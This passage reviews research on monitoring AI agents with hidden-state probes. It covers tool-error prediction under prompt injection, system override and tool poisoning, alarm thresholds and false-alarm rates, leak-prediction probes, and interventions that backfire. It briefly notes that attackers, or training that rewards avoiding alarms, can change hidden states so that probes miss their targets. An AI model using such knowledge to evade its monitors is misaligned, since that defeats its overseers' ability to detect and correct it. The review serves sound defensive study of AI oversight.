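A probe trained on outcomes can still fail when conditions change. In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) trained probes on ordinary runs to predict whether an agent's next tool call would be wrong. They tested the probes on new tasks, in ordinary runs and under three kinds of adversarial condition. The table gives AUROCs for the probe and three uncertainty signals, with higher uncertainty treated as a higher risk of error.

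| Model | Condition | Probe | Entropy | Log-probability | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash (9B) | Benign | 0.699 | 0.718 | 0.723 | 0.650 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.676 | 0.723 | 0.725 | 0.650 |
| | System override | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.720 | 0.742 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.711 | 0.733 | 0.738 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Benign | 0.621 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.704 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.642 | 0.819 | 0.819 | 0.750 |
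| | System override | 0.575 | 0.782 | 0.777 | 0.645 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.642 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.726 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Benign | 0.695 | 0.736 | 0.729 | 0.677 |
| | Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| | System override | 0.431 | 0.758 | 0.744 | 0.730 |
| | Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 | 0.756 | 0.673 |

Entropy and log-probability had higher AUROCs than the probe in all 12 rows, but after correction for multiple comparisons, the differences were significant only for Qwen2.5-14B under system override. In that setting, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.431, slightly worse than guessing, while all three uncertainty signals stayed above 0.72. Bhandari and Lingthep did not identify the cause.

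This is one of the better results for entropy, but the comparison favours it. The probe reads the last token of the prompt, before the agent has written anything. Entropy and log-probability are averaged over the tool call, so they are available only after the agent has written the call, though still before the software runs it. Self-consistency needs three extra generations per step to check whether the agent would make the same call again.

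The probes were weak even on ordinary runs, with AUROCs of 0.621 to 0.699. Bhandari and Lingthep had only 1,027 training examples across the three models, usually trained a separate probe for each step of a task, and used only the last layer. More data or an earlier layer might have helped.

The labels also limit what the result means for policy violations. A call counted as wrong if it differed from the benchmark's reference in its tool, arguments or order, so the wrong calls included those that obeyed an attacker and those that only misspelled an argument. Uncertainty over which argument to write is closely related to ordinary mistakes. Bhandari and Lingthep caution against extending their results to agent safety.

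### Settled, but not necessarily right

An agent that decides too early can ignore later evidence, so a monitor might look for the moment it settles on a course. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required looking up documents. They took the hidden state at the fourth step of each run and calculated

similarity = average of cos(h(i), h(j)) over all pairs of runs i and j

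The cosine similarity of two hidden states is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. High similarity was meant to show that the runs had converged. It correlated with less variation in the number of steps per run (r = −0.35), and the pattern recurred in two other models.

Runs that read the same documents end up in similar states, which explains much of this relationship. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation better (r = −0.63), and once Mehta and Datta accounted for it, the hidden states added no detectable predictive power. The relationship between hidden states and variation was also absent on hard questions (r = −0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

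Convergence did not indicate whether the agent was right. Average similarity was 0.903 for the 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 for the 21 on which it usually repeated the same wrong answer, and the difference was not significant. An alarm for early commitment would therefore not distinguish the two groups.

A monitor given three partial runs of a question predicted whether the runs would vary, with an AUROC of 0.81. This figure appears to come from the most and least variable fifths of the questions, which are easier to tell apart than the rest. Answering a question three times is feasible, but an agent that makes purchases or sends emails would need to do the extra runs in a simulation.

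Mehta and Datta also instructed the agent at step three to commit to a strategy. Runs with this instruction varied 28% less than runs with a neutral message of similar length, but accuracy did not improve. The agent still missed the four questions it had consistently answered wrongly without the instruction.

### From a probe score to an alarm

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, sets out what an operator has to specify before a probe's score can justify an action:

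- the event that the monitor should predict;
- the text and other information available to competing monitors at the same moment;
- which cases count as the same task, so that near-copies don't appear in both training and test data;
- when the monitor reads the score, relative to the action;
- whether false alarms count per step, per request or per task;
- the baseline that the probe has to beat;
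- the healthy cases used to set the threshold;
- the costs of running the monitor, reviewing its alarms and intervening.

False alarms add up over an agent's steps, just as they do over the tokens of a response. If errors are independent, a 5% false-alarm rate per step gives a ten-step task a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) reports this problem with a probe that predicts leaks. One agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token, and before each call to the model, the probe predicted whether the output would contain the secret. On Qwen3-32B, with a threshold set to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the leaks, but stopping the agent at any alarm would have halted most harmless runs.

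Raghav's probe also flagged disclosures that the rules allowed. It had learned to predict whether the agent would share the information, not whether sharing it would break a rule. A classifier based on word counts did almost as well on the same calls (AUROC 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe), so most of the benefit came from training on examples of leaks.

A threshold also needs enough healthy cases behind it. Suppose an operator sets it at the highest score among m healthy tasks. The true false-alarm rate can exceed a limit α only if all m tasks happened to score below the top α of the distribution, which has a probability of (1 − α)^m. To keep that probability below δ, the operator needs

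m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

At 95% confidence, this gives 59 independent healthy tasks for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit. Ten steps from one task don't count as ten tasks, because steps from the same task tend to resemble one another.

Gao applied these requirements to hidden-state probes on four problems. The table shows the share of target events each probe detected when its threshold was set to limit false alarms to 5% or 10%. It also shows the actual false-alarm rate for the 10% limit.

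| Event to predict | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes request | 0.945 | 50.0% | 64.6% | 2.0% |
| Refusal | 0.934 | 71.9% | 77.8% | 8.7% |
| Agent obeys an injected instruction | 0.803 | 5.3% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Agent fails a web task | 0.874 | no valid threshold | no valid threshold | – |

The web-task probe had only 23 independent healthy cases for setting a threshold, too few for either false-alarm limit. The injection probe had 100, but its false-alarm rate on new tasks was nearly twice the limit. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, a gap that large would have occurred by chance only about 0.2% of the time. A second version of this probe, which averaged the hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% limit.

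Gao distinguishes three claims that such results can support. The weakest is that a probe can read a property from hidden states. The middle claim is that the probe adds to what a text monitor could predict at the same moment. The strongest is that the probe catches enough cases on new tasks while staying within a fixed false-alarm limit. The first two probes in the table supported the middle claim, and the two agent probes supported only the weakest. None supported the strongest, for which Gao required a probe to catch 80% of cases. That threshold is a choice, and an operator whose response to alarms is harmless might accept 72%.

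These thresholds apply only if nobody is trying to evade the monitor. An attacker, or training that rewards a model for avoiding alarms, can alter hidden states so that a probe misses what it was built to detect.

Even an accurate alarm can make results worse if the agent handles the interruption badly. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) used a small language model to predict when an agent would fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On one set of questions, these interventions lowered the success rate of an agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 from 64.0% to 38.5% or less.

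They describe the change in the success rate as

change = p × r − (1 − p) × d

where p is the share of tasks that would fail without intervention, r is the share of those that intervention rescues, and d is the share of otherwise successful tasks that it ruins. Intervention helps only if p is greater than d / (r + d). In a pilot on the household game ALFWorld, r was about 12% and d about 56%, so the agent had to fail more than 82% of the time for intervention to be worthwhile. It failed about 89% of the time, and intervention did help a little.

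Policy violations are usually much rarer than that. If one task in 1,000 led to a breach and intervention prevented 90% of breaches, intervention would do more harm than good once it ruined more than about 0.09% of healthy tasks. This assumes that a breach and a ruined task are equally bad. If a breach were 100 times worse, the limit would rise to about 9%.
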